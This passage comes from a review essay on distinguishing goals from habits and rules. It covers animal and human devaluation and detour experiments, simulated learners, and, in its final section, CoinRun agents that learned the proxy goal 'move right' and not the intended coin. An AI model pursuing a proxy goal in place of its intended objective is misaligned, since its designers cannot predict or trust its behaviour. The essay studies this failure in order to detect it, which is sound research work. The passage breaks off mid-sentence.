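On Dickinson's account, an action is goal-directed only if the animal knows that the action causes the outcome, currently wants that outcome, and uses that desire in deciding whether to act. This is stricter than asking whether a goal description predicts behaviour well. "It seeks pellets" predicts an overtrained rat's pressing well as long as the pellets keep their value.

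Devaluation needs both conditions at once. A companion test, contingency degradation, concentrates on the first by changing what the action causes while leaving the food as desirable as before. Suppose a rat that presses during a given second has a 5% chance of a pellet, and a rat that does not press has none. The experimenters then start delivering free pellets, also with a 5% chance, in the seconds without a press. Pressing leads to food as often as it ever did, but it no longer makes food more likely:

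P(food given a press) − P(food given no press) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

If food starts to arrive whether or not the animal presses the lever, an animal that presses because pressing causes food should slow down, while one whose pressing is triggered by the lever should continue, at least at first. Experimenters can check that the free food isn't merely filling or distracting the animal by training a second action for a different food, which still depends on that action.

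Contingency degradation is harder to interpret than devaluation because the animal gets feedback while the relationship between pressing and reward changes. A learner that stores one value for pressing and another for waiting will eventually learn that waiting brings as much reward. It could then stop pressing without having learned what pressing causes.

Neither test gives direct evidence of a habit. De Wit and colleagues point out that someone may keep responding after devaluation because of a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the behaviour looks the same in both cases. Brain lesion studies in rats can separate the two because different brain systems contribute to each.

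### Five failures to overtrain people

Tricomi and colleagues reported the first overtraining effect in people in 2009. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms and corn chips, for either one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect, the last two times with Tricomi's own procedure outside a scanner.

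| Experiment | Action | Devaluation | People | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Press a pedal to avoid a shock to one wrist | Disconnect the shocks to that wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | Remove that earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | Press the correct key to win coins | Announce that some coins now cost points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
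| 3A | Press keys for snacks (New York) | Eat one snack until it is no longer wanted | 64 | One or three days, averaging 1,897 or 8,642 presses |
| 3B | Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | Eat one snack until it is no longer wanted | 51 | One or three days, averaging 2,105 or 11,407 presses |

Devaluation changed behaviour in all five experiments. In the shock experiment, for example, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74% on average, and those for the other wrist by only 2%. But more practice did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the experiments. There was a hint of an effect in the noise experiment (p = 0.062), but the effect did not follow the amount of training, since people with 96 trials per signal did not differ from those with four. In New York, devaluation reduced pressing for the unwanted snack by 0.24 presses a second after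 one day of training and by 0.40 after three. In the last three experiments, the data were about four times as likely if practice made no difference as if it did.

These results don't show that people lack habits. Participants in every experiment made some responses for the devalued outcome, and a few days may be too short to form a habit. One diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average. Healthy people may also acquire habits in the laboratory but override them when they have time to think. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) supports this. Its overtrained participants favoured the more practised responses when they answered within about half a second to a second, but hardly did so when they took two and a half to three seconds. A rule may therefore predict a person's fast responses, and a goal may predict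 their slow ones.

Pool and colleagues, working at several sites, and Gera and colleagues, testing people in a scanner, also failed to replicate Tricomi's result. Most of their participants barely adjusted their pressing even after one day of training, and both teams suggested that habits had formed within that day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, propose the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot, so they might have been earning it for later, or trying to score well.

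To test this, they replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars that earned money, then announced that one of the two would now reduce the participant's winnings. Both the 55 people with one day of training and the 52 with three days responded much less for that item. A cluster analysis classed 71 of the 107 as clearly sensitive to the change, including 40 of the 52 with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one. If habits had formed within a day, most people in both groups should have kept pressing for the item.

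Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also found that the less people disliked the devalued outcome, the less they adjusted their pressing (a rank correlation of 0.32). The equivalent correlations in the data from Pool's and Gera's teams were 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest and come from unplanned analyses, so they hardly explain every case of persistence. They do show how an experimenter can mistake a goal for a rule, because someone who keeps pressing to take the chips home is pursuing an outcome that the experimenter didn't devalue.

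### What three kinds of learner do

Rats and people may use several methods at once, but an algorithm's method is known. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, set out three kinds of learner. A model-based learner's model records which states follow from which actions and how rewarding each state is. A model-free learner usually stores a value Q for each action in each state, which estimates the total future reward. Future rewards count for less the later they come, by a discount factor γ per step. A common way to learn these values is to adjust them after every step:

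new Q = old Q + η × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

Here η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1.

The third kind of learner uses the successor representation, a stored prediction of which states will follow. For each starting point and each later state x, it holds M(x), the expected number of future visits to x, discounted by γ for every step of delay. It stores the reward R(x) of each state separately and obtains a value by combining them:

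value = sum over all states x of M(x) × R(x)

Suppose that going left from the start of a maze leads through a left corridor to box A, where the food is worth 10, and going right leads through a right corridor to box B, where the food is worth 4. The corridors contain no food, and γ is 0.9. After enough training, all three learners value going left at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. For going left, the successor learner stores an M of 1 for the left corridor and 0.9 for box A, so it computes the value as 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

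The experimenters now either make the food in box A worthless or leave the food unchanged and swap the corridors' connections, so that the left corridor leads to box B and the right to box A. The learners discover the change by starting in the corridors and walking to the boxes, without passing through the original start. Then the experimenters put them back at the original start and watch their first choice.

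| Learner | Food in box A becomes worthless | Corridor connections are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Left 9, right 3.6: goes left | Left 9, right 3.6: goes left |
| Model-based | Left 0, right 3.6: goes right | Left 3.6, right 9: goes right |
| Successor representation | Left 0, right 3.6: goes right | Left 9, right 3.6: goes left |

The model-free learner has updated its values in the corridors but not at the start, so it goes left both times. The model-based learner recalculates and chooses well both times. The successor learner passes the devaluation test because the new reward enters its sum immediately. It fails after the swap because it still has the old prediction stored, that going left leads to box A.

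The successor learner can also fail after some reward changes, because its predictions assume its old way of behaving. For example, the right corridor might have a side door, which the learner never uses, to box C, where the food is worth 2. If that food becomes worth 20, a planner values going right at 18. The successor learner's stored predictions include no visits to C after going right, so it still values going right at 3.6.

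The example also shows why the first choice matters so much. With a learning rate of one half, the model-free learner goes left on its first trial after the devaluation, enters a corridor that it now values at 0, and lowers its value for going left from 9 to 4.5. It goes left again, which lowers the value to 2.25. On the third trial it goes right, and from then on it chooses like the planner. Withholding the food would not have prevented this change, because the corridor's new value was enough to lower the learner's value for going left.

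Daw, Niv and Dayan used the first two kinds of learner to explain the results with rats in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). In their model, an animal has both a planner and a store of values, and follows whichever is less uncertain. The planner makes better use of limited experience, so it controls behaviour early in training. With more practice the stored values become reliable, but working through a chain of consequences still introduces errors. The stored values then take over, and the animal becomes insensitive to devaluation, as Adams's overtrained rats did.

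Momennejad and colleagues compared the two kinds of change in people in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017). Participants learned two chains of states that ended in different rewards. Then, starting from the middle of the chains, they learned either that the rewards had changed places or that each middle state now led to the end of the other chain. Both changes reversed which starting state was better. People revised their preference in both cases, but more successfully when the rewards had changed. Neither pure planning nor a pure successor representation predicts this pattern, and Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine the two.

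A learner can therefore pass a devaluation test and still fail to find a new route to a valued target. Blocked-route experiments directly test whether it can find one.

### A table of four rules that looks like planning

Many studies of planning in people use a different test, the two-step task. Suppose action A leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and to a green screen otherwise, while action B does the reverse. Each screen gives a reward with its own probability, which drifts slowly. If someone chooses A, happens to land on green, and gets a reward, a planner will switch to B, because green currently seems good and B is more likely to lead there. A simple model-free learner will repeat A, because choosing A was just followed by a reward.

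In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015), Akam, Costa and Dayan showed in simulations that a learner can switch in the way a planner does without planning at all. It only needs richer inputs, namely the screen it last saw and whether it won there. A table with four entries is then enough:

| Last screen | Last result | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Win | A |
| Blue | No win | B |
| Green | Win | B |
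| Green | No win | A |

The table doesn't include what A and B lead to. Ordinary model-free learning can find this table, because its entries are right more often than not while the payouts change slowly. Akam and colleagues describe a second strategy, in which the learner infers from recent results which screen is currently good and has a stored response for each case. The usual analysis can classify either strategy as planning. This is especially worrying with animals, because they often train on the task long enough to learn such rules.

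De Wit and colleagues report that, in several studies, people who appeared more model-based on the two-step task also adjusted better to devaluation, while their model-free scores were unrelated to how well they adjusted. This is one reason to think that the two tests have something in common. But the four-entry table is a rule description, and within the task it was learned for, it predicts as well as a goal does. If the experimenters swap the two actions' usual destinations and let the learner discover this without any payouts, a planner should reverse its choices at once, whereas the table would stay the same until new payouts corrected it.

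The same difficulty would affect a devaluation test on an agent that had met many devaluations in training. It could have learned "when a reward has just been spoiled, avoid the action that produced it" as one more rule. Adams and Dickinson's rats had no such practice, so a rule of this kind is a much less plausible explanation of their behaviour.

### Simulated learners that were designed to pass

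The model of Daw and colleagues contains a planner that must respond to devaluation and a store of values that cannot do so without relearning. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards on the competition between striatal learning systems* (2013) modifies that model and checks that it still becomes resistant to devaluation. The simulated learner received a reward only if it pressed a lever and then entered a food tray. Simulations like these test whether a theory of animal behaviour reproduces the data. They don't show that training has given a learner a goal, because the modellers built in the planner that responds to devaluation.

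In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* (2024), Han, Doya and colleagues trained a neural network to control a simulated robot with a camera in a T-shaped maze. The left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500. The network summarises what the robot is about to do in four numbers, called its intention, and computes two versions of them. The habitual version depends only on what the robot has seen. The goal-directed version also depends on an image of the desired outcome, and the robot searches for an intention that it predicts will lead to a view matching that image.

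Each version comes with a standard deviation σ, which measures its uncertainty. The robot acts on a weighted average of the two, and the weight of the habitual version is:

(1/σ²habit) / (1/σ²habit + 1/σ²goal)

If the habitual version is half as uncertain as the other, its weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Practice made the habitual version more precise, so its weight grew.

Han and colleagues devalued the left exit after 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps of training and recorded the next two trials for 50 separately trained robots in each condition. The robots switched significantly towards the right exit after the two shorter training periods, but changed much less after the two longer ones. Some robots started towards the left exit and then turned round. When learning continued, robots with more training before the change also took longer to relearn.

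This looks like the overtraining effect in rats, but the experimenters devalued the left exit by replacing its goal image with one of the right exit. The robot did not have to infer that the right exit was preferable once the left was worthless. In terms of Dickinson's criteria, it had learned what its actions lead to, but the experimenters supplied the change in its goal. The goal-directed part was built to follow whatever image it received, so the experiment tests how strongly a practised habit competes with a new instruction.

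*Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the robot. With no further training, it could go to the place shown in a given image, or seek or avoid a colour, in at least 97% of trials. This is good evidence of flexible control. But the programmer provided each goal, and the study did not address how an agent might choose its own. The goal description also predicts so well here partly because the robot, unlike a model-free game-playing agent, was designed to search for intentions whose predicted views fit the goal it is given.

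### A devaluation test for trained AI agents

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation test for a language-model agent, though Schulz and Scheuber have not run it. They are interested in compulsive behaviour, which some theories attribute to excessively strong habits and others to weak goal-directed control. One copy of the agent trains briefly on a task where it earns rewards by responding to cues, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenters then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless, and test the agent without feedback.

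The two theories predict different patterns if an agent keeps responding for the devalued outcome:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent persists | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Its knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| After silencing the internal pathway from cue to response | Still persists | Stops responding for the devalued outcome |

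The last row describes a causal intervention, in which experimenters change a network's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Schulz and Scheuber base most of their argument on it, because simple tasks like this one can be solved in many ways, so behaviour alone narrows down the explanation very little. The intervention is possible only if the experimenters can tell the two pathways apart.

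Language models create a further difficulty because their training text describes human habits. An agent might persist after long training because people in that text do. Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing it with a "told copy", the same agent given a written account of the long training instead of the training itself. If the told copy behaves in the same way, experimenters cannot distinguish the effect of the training from the effect of reading about it. Schulz and Scheuber also note that GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text. Akam and colleagues' objection applies to such evidence unless someone excludes the simpler rules that would produce the same choices.

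Telling a language agent that an outcome is worthless is close to replacing its instructions. Most game-playing agents cannot be told this, because their inputs do not include the value of outcomes. Changing the reward cannot affect such an agent's behaviour unless someone updates its weights.

The experimenters would have to retrain the agent separately, as they do with rats. They could place the invented agent whose exit was always to the east next to exits in a different room, and penalise it for entering them until it stayed away. They would then switch learning off and return it to the original room, with everything it could see before still visible. "Seeks the exit" predicts that the agent will no longer walk to the exit, provided that it links its first steps to where they lead, while "steps east" predicts that it still will.

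If the agent did walk to the exit, that would not rule out the exit having been its target. A model-free agent could have learned to reach exits in many different rooms and still take the same first steps after the retraining, like the model-free learner in the two-path maze. "It seeks the exit" could then predict the agent's behaviour well when the layout changes but badly when the exit's value changes.

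If the agent stayed put, the experimenters would have to rule out a general reluctance to move. Retraining changes weights that the network uses everywhere, so a penalty near exits might discourage all movement. To test for this, they could use a version of Adams and Dickinson's control, training the agent to reach two kinds of target, such as a door and a ladder, and then penalising only the door. A general reluctance to move would affect both, while a goal description predicts that the agent will avoid the door and still go to the ladder.

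## Blocked routes and shortcuts in rats, people and simulated learners

Outcome devaluation changes a target's value, whereas a detour test changes the route to it. Psychologists began to use detours because they disagreed about how animals solve problems. At the end of the nineteenth century, Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes and concluded that they found the way out by chance, then gradually came to repeat whatever had worked. Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War, objected that the cats could escape only by trial and error because they could not see everything they needed to solve the problem. He preferred to block the direct route to food and leave a roundabout route in plain sight.

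Graziano (1956), in *A Gestalt Versus a Stimulus Response Analysis of Reasoning in the Rat*, describes how Maier adapted the idea for rats in 1929. The rats explored a maze and learned to reach food by an alley that began at a distant box. Maier then put them next to the food, with a wire cage in the way. They tried to get through, over and round the cage. Eventually they all turned away from the food, climbed a wall to the distant box and took the alley. Maier concluded that they had combined separate experiences into a new pattern.

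Clark Hull replied in 1935 that learned responses could produce the same solution. In his simplified version, hungry rats learn to run to a food box from two places, the start and a side box. Later, when thirsty, they learn to run from the start to the side box, or to a dead-end box, for water. The experimenter then blocks the direct alley from the start to the food and puts a hungry rat at the start. Maier would expect the rat to go through the side box, and so did Hull. On Hull's account, the side box already makes the rat prepare to eat. During the water training, this preparation becomes attached to the alley that leads to the side box, and hunger later revives it.

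The psychologist Charles Osgood noticed that Hull's explanation requires the food training to come first. When it does, both theories predict that the rats will reach the food, so their success doesn't favour either theory. If the water training comes first, Hull's theory predicts that the rats will choose at random, while Maier's predicts that they will still succeed. Graziano designed an experiment to compare the two orders.

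### Three paths and one block

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik designed a more demanding detour test in 1930. Their maze had a short, a medium and a long path to the food, and the short and medium paths joined before reaching the food. Blocking the short path before the junction left the medium path open, but blocking the shared section after the junction closed both.

A rat with a stored order of preference (short, then medium, then long) should try the medium path after either block. A rat with a map should try it only after the first block, and go straight to the long path after the second. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, use the same maze to illustrate how a model-based learner differs from a model-free one. The successor representation would not be enough here either, because a learner that had just met the block on the short path would have updated its predictions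 for that path, but not for the start of the medium one.

Tolman and Honzik (1930) reported that rats took the long path, and credited them with "insight". *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues, 2011) showed one way a brain might make this choice. The simulated rat learns which places connect to which. A signal then spreads backwards from the goal, weakening at each connection, and the rat follows the strongest signal. This shows that planning would be enough for the task, but not that Tolman and Honzik's rats planned. Later critics also questioned the original experiment's methods.

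### The sunburst maze

Tolman's best-known detour experiment offered rats paths they had never seen. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946) began *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* by admitting a problem with Tolman's theory that rats "expect" food at a place. As commonly understood, the theory predicted that a hungry rat that expects food at the end of a path will run down that path. Stimulus-response theorists predicted the same run, so the two sides differed only in vocabulary. Tolman and his colleagues therefore redefined the term so that a rat expects food at a location if, when its trained path is blocked and other paths are available, it takes the one that points straight at that location.

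The experimenters trained 56 female rats to cross a round table, go through a walled alley on the far side, turn left, turn right twice and run along a last straight stretch to the food. The only light in the room was a 5-watt lamp six inches behind the food box. After five complete runs, each rat had one test. For the test, they removed the food box and the path beyond the alley, blocked the alley, and set up 18 straight paths radiating from the table. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been.

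A rat that has memorised a chain of turns cannot continue it once the alley is blocked. If it does the most similar thing available, it should take path 9 or 10, the nearest to the alley. A rat that knows where the food was should take path 6.

Three rats made no choice within six minutes. Nineteen of the other 53 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, compared with about 8% expected by chance for each of the 12 paths that counted. Only 9% chose path 9 or 10. Path 1, at the right-hand edge, was the second most popular, chosen by nine rats. Tolman and colleagues dismissed this as a possible artefact of the apparatus.

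By the experimenters' own definition, though, 34 of the 53 rats did not expect food at its old location. The experimenters suggested that these rats had not had enough training to learn it. That may be true, but they changed their account of what the rats believed after seeing the result. The psychologist Robert Woodworth pointed out that the food box was visibly gone, so a rat that wanted food had little reason to run to its old location. Unless the experimenter specifies beforehand what the rat believes about the missing box, saying that the rat wants the food hardly predicts that it will take path 6.

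### Heading for the lamp

A rat that simply ran towards the lamp would also have chosen path 6. Suppose a description based on a map and the rule "head for the light" both give path 6 a probability of 0.9 and divide the rest equally among the other 11 paths. No number of rats choosing path 6 would then change the odds between the two descriptions. If the experimenters moved the lamp behind path 12, the map-based description would still give path 6 a probability of 0.9, but the rule would give it only about 0.009. A single rat choosing path 6 would then multiply the odds in favour of the map-based description by 99.

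Tolman and colleagues argued from the rats' errors instead of moving the lamp. Paths 5 and 7 offered much the same view of the lamp as path 6, so a rat drawn to the light should often have chosen them, yet only five rats did. This was a good kind of argument, but the rats had explored for three and a half minutes on average before choosing, and might have picked out the path with the best view.

Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 13 published studies, including the original, with 47 experiments between them. Gentry, Brown and Kaplan (1947) and Birch and Korn (1958) closely copied the maze and the training, but tested rats with the lamp in various positions. Their rats favoured neither the shortcut nor paths towards the lamp. In a circular version, the food and the lamp were on one side of the table and the trained route started from the other. Most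 rats chose paths next to the trained route, and these led directly away from both the food and the lamp.

Duvelle and Grieves classified each experiment by the kind of path that its subjects chose most, provided that they chose it more often than chance:

| Preferred path | Share of the 47 experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the trained path | 32% |
| No preference | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| Some other unremarkable path | 13% |
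| At the outer edge | 6% |
| Determined by a light | 6% |

They counted ties in favour of the shortcut, so 17% is, if anything, too high. No later experiment reproduced the strong and specific preference that Tolman's rats showed. The reviewers considered several possible explanations, including the rats' breeding, sex, earlier maze training and scent trails, but none satisfactorily explained the difference.

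The usual textbook objection, that the rats ran to the lamp, therefore has little support from rats but more from people. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, tested people in a virtual version of the maze. When they moved the light before the test, people chose unsystematically, favouring neither the corridor to the old goal nor the one to the light. In a later virtual version by Doner and colleagues, many people followed the light when it moved.

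A rule such as "take the path nearest the old one" predicts the most common preference in the table, but it is right in only a third of the experiments. Gentry and colleagues also found that untrained rats tended to choose the same paths, so the shape of the maze may partly explain the preference. Usually one of the two neighbouring paths was more likely than the other to cross the old route, but Duvelle and Grieves found that the animals did not prefer it. This is evidence against the goal-based explanation that they were trying to go round the block and rejoin their old route.

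Failing to take the shortcut is also weak evidence that a person doesn't know where the goal is. After the test, Wilson and Wilson asked people to point to the goal from the centre of the maze. The group that took the shortcut most often was no more accurate than the others. Many people evidently knew roughly where the goal was but took another route.

An animal can also find a shortcut without a map, by keeping a running total of its own movements that gives it the direction and distance of the food from wherever it stands. *Navigating with grid and place cells in cluttered environments* (Edvardsen, Bicanski and Burgess, 2020) tested whether a simulated navigator that can use such directions could reproduce the shortcut in the sunburst maze. In one experiment, four blind rats, which could not have used the lamp, preferred the shortcut. But running totals accumulate errors, so an animal using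 this method should often choose the paths beside the shortcut, and Tolman's rats chose those paths less often than chance.

### A maze that changed 25 times

The sunburst maze yields only one choice per rat, which is very little behaviour to compare with any description. De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) collected far more in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* by giving each subject up to 250 trials. Nine rats ran in a maze two metres square, built from 100 removable tiles. Eighteen people explored a virtual copy, in which fog hid all but the neighbouring tiles. Simulated learners moved on a ten-by-ten grid. The reward was always on the same unmarked tile, and a black sheet along one side was the only landmark.

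The subjects first learned to reach the reward with every tile in place. The experimenters then removed tiles to create impassable gaps, using 25 layouts with ten trials on each. Each trial in a layout started from a different place and lasted up to 45 seconds. The later starting points required more roundabout routes, some of which led away from the reward at first.

The three simulated learners began with ideal knowledge of the complete maze. One was model-free, one was model-based and one used the successor representation. The model-based learner corrected its map whenever it came next to a change, then used the map to calculate the shortest route. The other two adjusted their stored values or predictions after each move.

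De Cothi and colleagues fitted a learner to each rat or person by making the learner follow that subject's route and learn along the way. At each step, they converted the learner's values into probabilities for the available moves and noted the probability of the move the subject made. They then searched for the learning rate and discount factor that made the subject's whole sequence of moves most probable.

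| | People | Rats |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood advantage of the successor learner over the model-based one | 538 | 225 |
| Log-likelihood advantage of the successor learner over the model-free one | 1,911 | 842 |
| Trials on which the successor learner fitted best | 70% | 60% |

Next they let the learners choose their own routes. For each subject they ran 100 copies of each learner, trained only on the routes that subject had taken through earlier layouts. This is close to the test of extra predictive value, although they had fitted the learning rate and discount factor to the same subject's behaviour. The successor learner's routes were again the closest overall to those of both species. People's routes were closer to the planner's in the first five trials on a new layout, and later became more like the successor learner's.

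### What success leaves out

The model-based learner reached the reward most often, and its overall performance was the closest to people's. In the last five trials on each layout, its success rate did not differ significantly from theirs. Someone who had recorded only success rates might well have reached a different conclusion, that people navigate by planning. De Cothi and colleagues explicitly warn against choosing a model based on overall performance.

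The learners made different mistakes. The model-free learner stayed in the same region near a barrier and often failed when the new route led away from the reward. The successor learner made similar mistakes at first but avoided dead ends after a few trials. The planner sometimes chose badly while its map was out of date, and explored widely until it had corrected the map.

A smaller invented maze shows why such mistakes are informative. Two starting points each have a corridor to a shared bridge that leads to the reward, and each also has a longer route that avoids the bridge. The experimenters remove the bridge. An agent starting from the first point finds the gap, turns back and takes the long route to the reward. The experimenters then move it to the second starting point. A planner takes the long route at once. An agent that relies on stored values has not yet updated its values for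 the second corridor, so it walks to the missing bridge again. Both agents reach the reward on both trials, and only the second walk to the gap distinguishes them. Researchers who force detours on a neural network can record the same kind of mistake.

Researchers can also design mazes in which the first move helps distinguish planning from simple heuristics. *Approximate planning in spatial search* describes an experiment with 100 people in which planning models predicted a preference among the available first moves and simple heuristics did not.

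Comparing errors can only rank the descriptions that someone has written down, and the successor learner's better fit than the model-free learner's is weaker evidence than it seems. In this maze the reward was always on the same tile. The successor learner's sum of expected visits times rewards therefore reduces to one stored number per tile, and its updating rule changes that number exactly as a model-free learner of tile values would. We cannot tell from the routes whether rats and people store a general prediction of where they will go or just a value for each place. Moving the reward could distinguish the two, as devaluation does.

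The planner may also have matched rats and people less closely because it never forgot a gap it had found and always knew which tile it was on. Rats and people had to remember the gaps and work out their position from one black sheet. A person who plans carefully but remembers the layout poorly would walk into some of the same dead ends as the successor learner, and de Cothi and colleagues did not include such a planner in the comparison. The rats may have had other purposes, since they spent more time than people along the maze's edge, and rats also look for safe places to groom.

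## CoinRun and an agent that follows a partner: naming the learned target

Engineers know what they rewarded a trained agent for, but they still have to find out what, if anything, it learned to pursue. The best-known attempt to do this uses CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

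### A coin in the wrong place

Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The network received only the current screen as input and had no memory of earlier ones. In training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. For the test, the researchers moved it to random reachable places. The agent still got past obstacles and monsters, but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, where there was no reward.

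An observer who assumed the agent had learned the intended goal, getting the coin, would have predicted the wrong behaviour. The goal "get to the right-hand end" predicts what the agent did, but so does the description "keep moving right, and jump when something is in the way", which doesn't include a target.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline implies, even when it had only seen coins at the end of the level. The coin may therefore have influenced it somewhat, which neither description predicts. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten separately trained agents and made the coin invisible in some tests. The average reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin, so these agents seem to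 have found coins only by accident.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a script that randomly moved right, jumped right, or moved right and down. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and the script in 55.50%. The researchers suggest the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping there while the coin was visible to its left.

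The script is a real alternative to a goal of reaching the end, but counting coins is a poor way to compare the two because neither description mentions the coin. A more useful measure would be how often the agent and the script reached the end, which Armstrong and colleagues do not report. They do describe a level in which the trained agent stayed on the left and would not go near some monsters, whereas the script would have kept moving right. The rule "move right" therefore needs an exception for monsters, but that exception doesn't introduce a target.

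### A few misplaced coins in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of training levels made the agents much less likely to ignore the coin in the test, and larger percentages helped more. They had described the experiment earlier in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), where a commenter read the graph as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents trained with misplaced coins died or got stuck more often.

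The large effect of so few levels is surprising. Suppose an agent always moves right and, like Armstrong and colleagues' agent, finds the coin by accident in 59% of the levels where it is misplaced. If only 2% of training levels have a misplaced coin, this agent misses the coin in 2% × 41%, or about 0.8%, of all training levels. From training scores alone, an observer could hardly distinguish it from an agent that always went for the coin.

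In Shah and colleagues' version, the training coins lay anywhere in the last fifth of each level. The agents also collected coins much nearer the start. "Get the coin" predicts this, whereas "go to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin" does not. But "move towards a visible coin, and otherwise move right" also predicts it, and is about as short as the goal description.

How much rare levels matter depends on what training optimises. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares maximising average reward with minimising the worst regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best achievable reward. An agent can do nearly as well as possible on average and still fail in the few levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one. Minimising the worst regret gives those levels full weight, however rare they are. The paper proves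 that goal misgeneralization is possible under the first objective but not the second. In its gridworld experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the worst regret.

### A wall that the agent could walk through

Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end, because the agent does both. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. An agent that sought the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it, while one that sought to move right should continue. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. If the trials were independent, we can be 95% confident that it stops at the wall no more than about 2.6% of the time.

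This is strong evidence against describing the agent's behaviour as "stay at the wall", but weaker evidence against "get to the wall". Every training level ended when the character reached the coin beside the wall, so the agent had no chance to learn what to do afterwards. An agent trying to touch the wall would have succeeded before passing through it, and that target alone does not predict what the agent would do next.

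The researchers also looked at the network's second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic shares most of its layers with the actor, which chooses actions. During training, when an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to choose it again. After training, as jbkjr and Langosco explain, the agent does not use the critic's estimate to choose its actions, so the two outputs can be inconsistent.

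Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In the permeable-wall test, the estimate was highest when the character was just left of the wall and fell after the character had gone through, but the actor kept moving right.

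The training levels help explain the disagreement between the actor and the critic. Moving right brought the character closer to the wall, where it got the reward, so an actor that always moved right worked well with a critic that rated the wall highly. The character could never move right past the wall during training, so nothing corrected the mismatch.

For predicting the network's actions, "move right" is a better description of its goal than "reach the wall". Someone who had inferred the goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour 114 times. But engineers could use the same network differently, for example by simulating several moves and choosing the one that leads to the screen the critic rates highest. That agent would probably stay by the wall. The goal therefore depends on both the network and how its outputs are used to choose actions. Even the actions may not reveal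 a single goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a maze network as pursuing several goals that depend on the context.

### "Move right" as a target and as a rule

The test with the permeable wall helped to identify the target, but it did not show that the agent had one. "Get as far right as possible" and "keep moving right" both predict that the agent will go through the wall, so more episodes of the same test would not distinguish them. jbkjr and Langosco had already come very close to calling "move right" a rule. They called it an "action space proxy", meaning that it is simple to state in terms of the agent's actions but not in terms of what the agent sees.

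The CoinRun experiments were only a limited test of whether the agent would pursue a target around new obstacles. Each new level arranged the obstacles differently, and the agent usually got past them. But the way forward still led right, so a rule of moving right and jumping could also succeed. A proper detour test would require the agent to move away from its supposed target for a while.

The CoinRun experiments did not test replanning. The permeable wall changed the agent's circumstances, but the agent didn't need a new sequence of actions to keep moving right.

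The best argument for saying the agent has a goal is that the same target held across different changes. After watching the agent run past misplaced coins, an observer who inferred "get as far right as possible" would correctly predict that it would also go through the wall. jbkjr and Langosco found the same behaviour with misplaced coins in a CoinRun model that other researchers had trained and published. Again, though, the rule predicts all of this. The target also does not hold under every change. Langosco and colleagues produced a capability failure in CoinRun by altering the image contrast, and "get as far right as possible" predicts this failure only if we add that the agent can no longer see properly.

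No published experiment appears to have used mirrored CoinRun levels, or levels where the only route leads left. Suppose that the agent can see the whole level and is able to walk left. The three descriptions would then predict:

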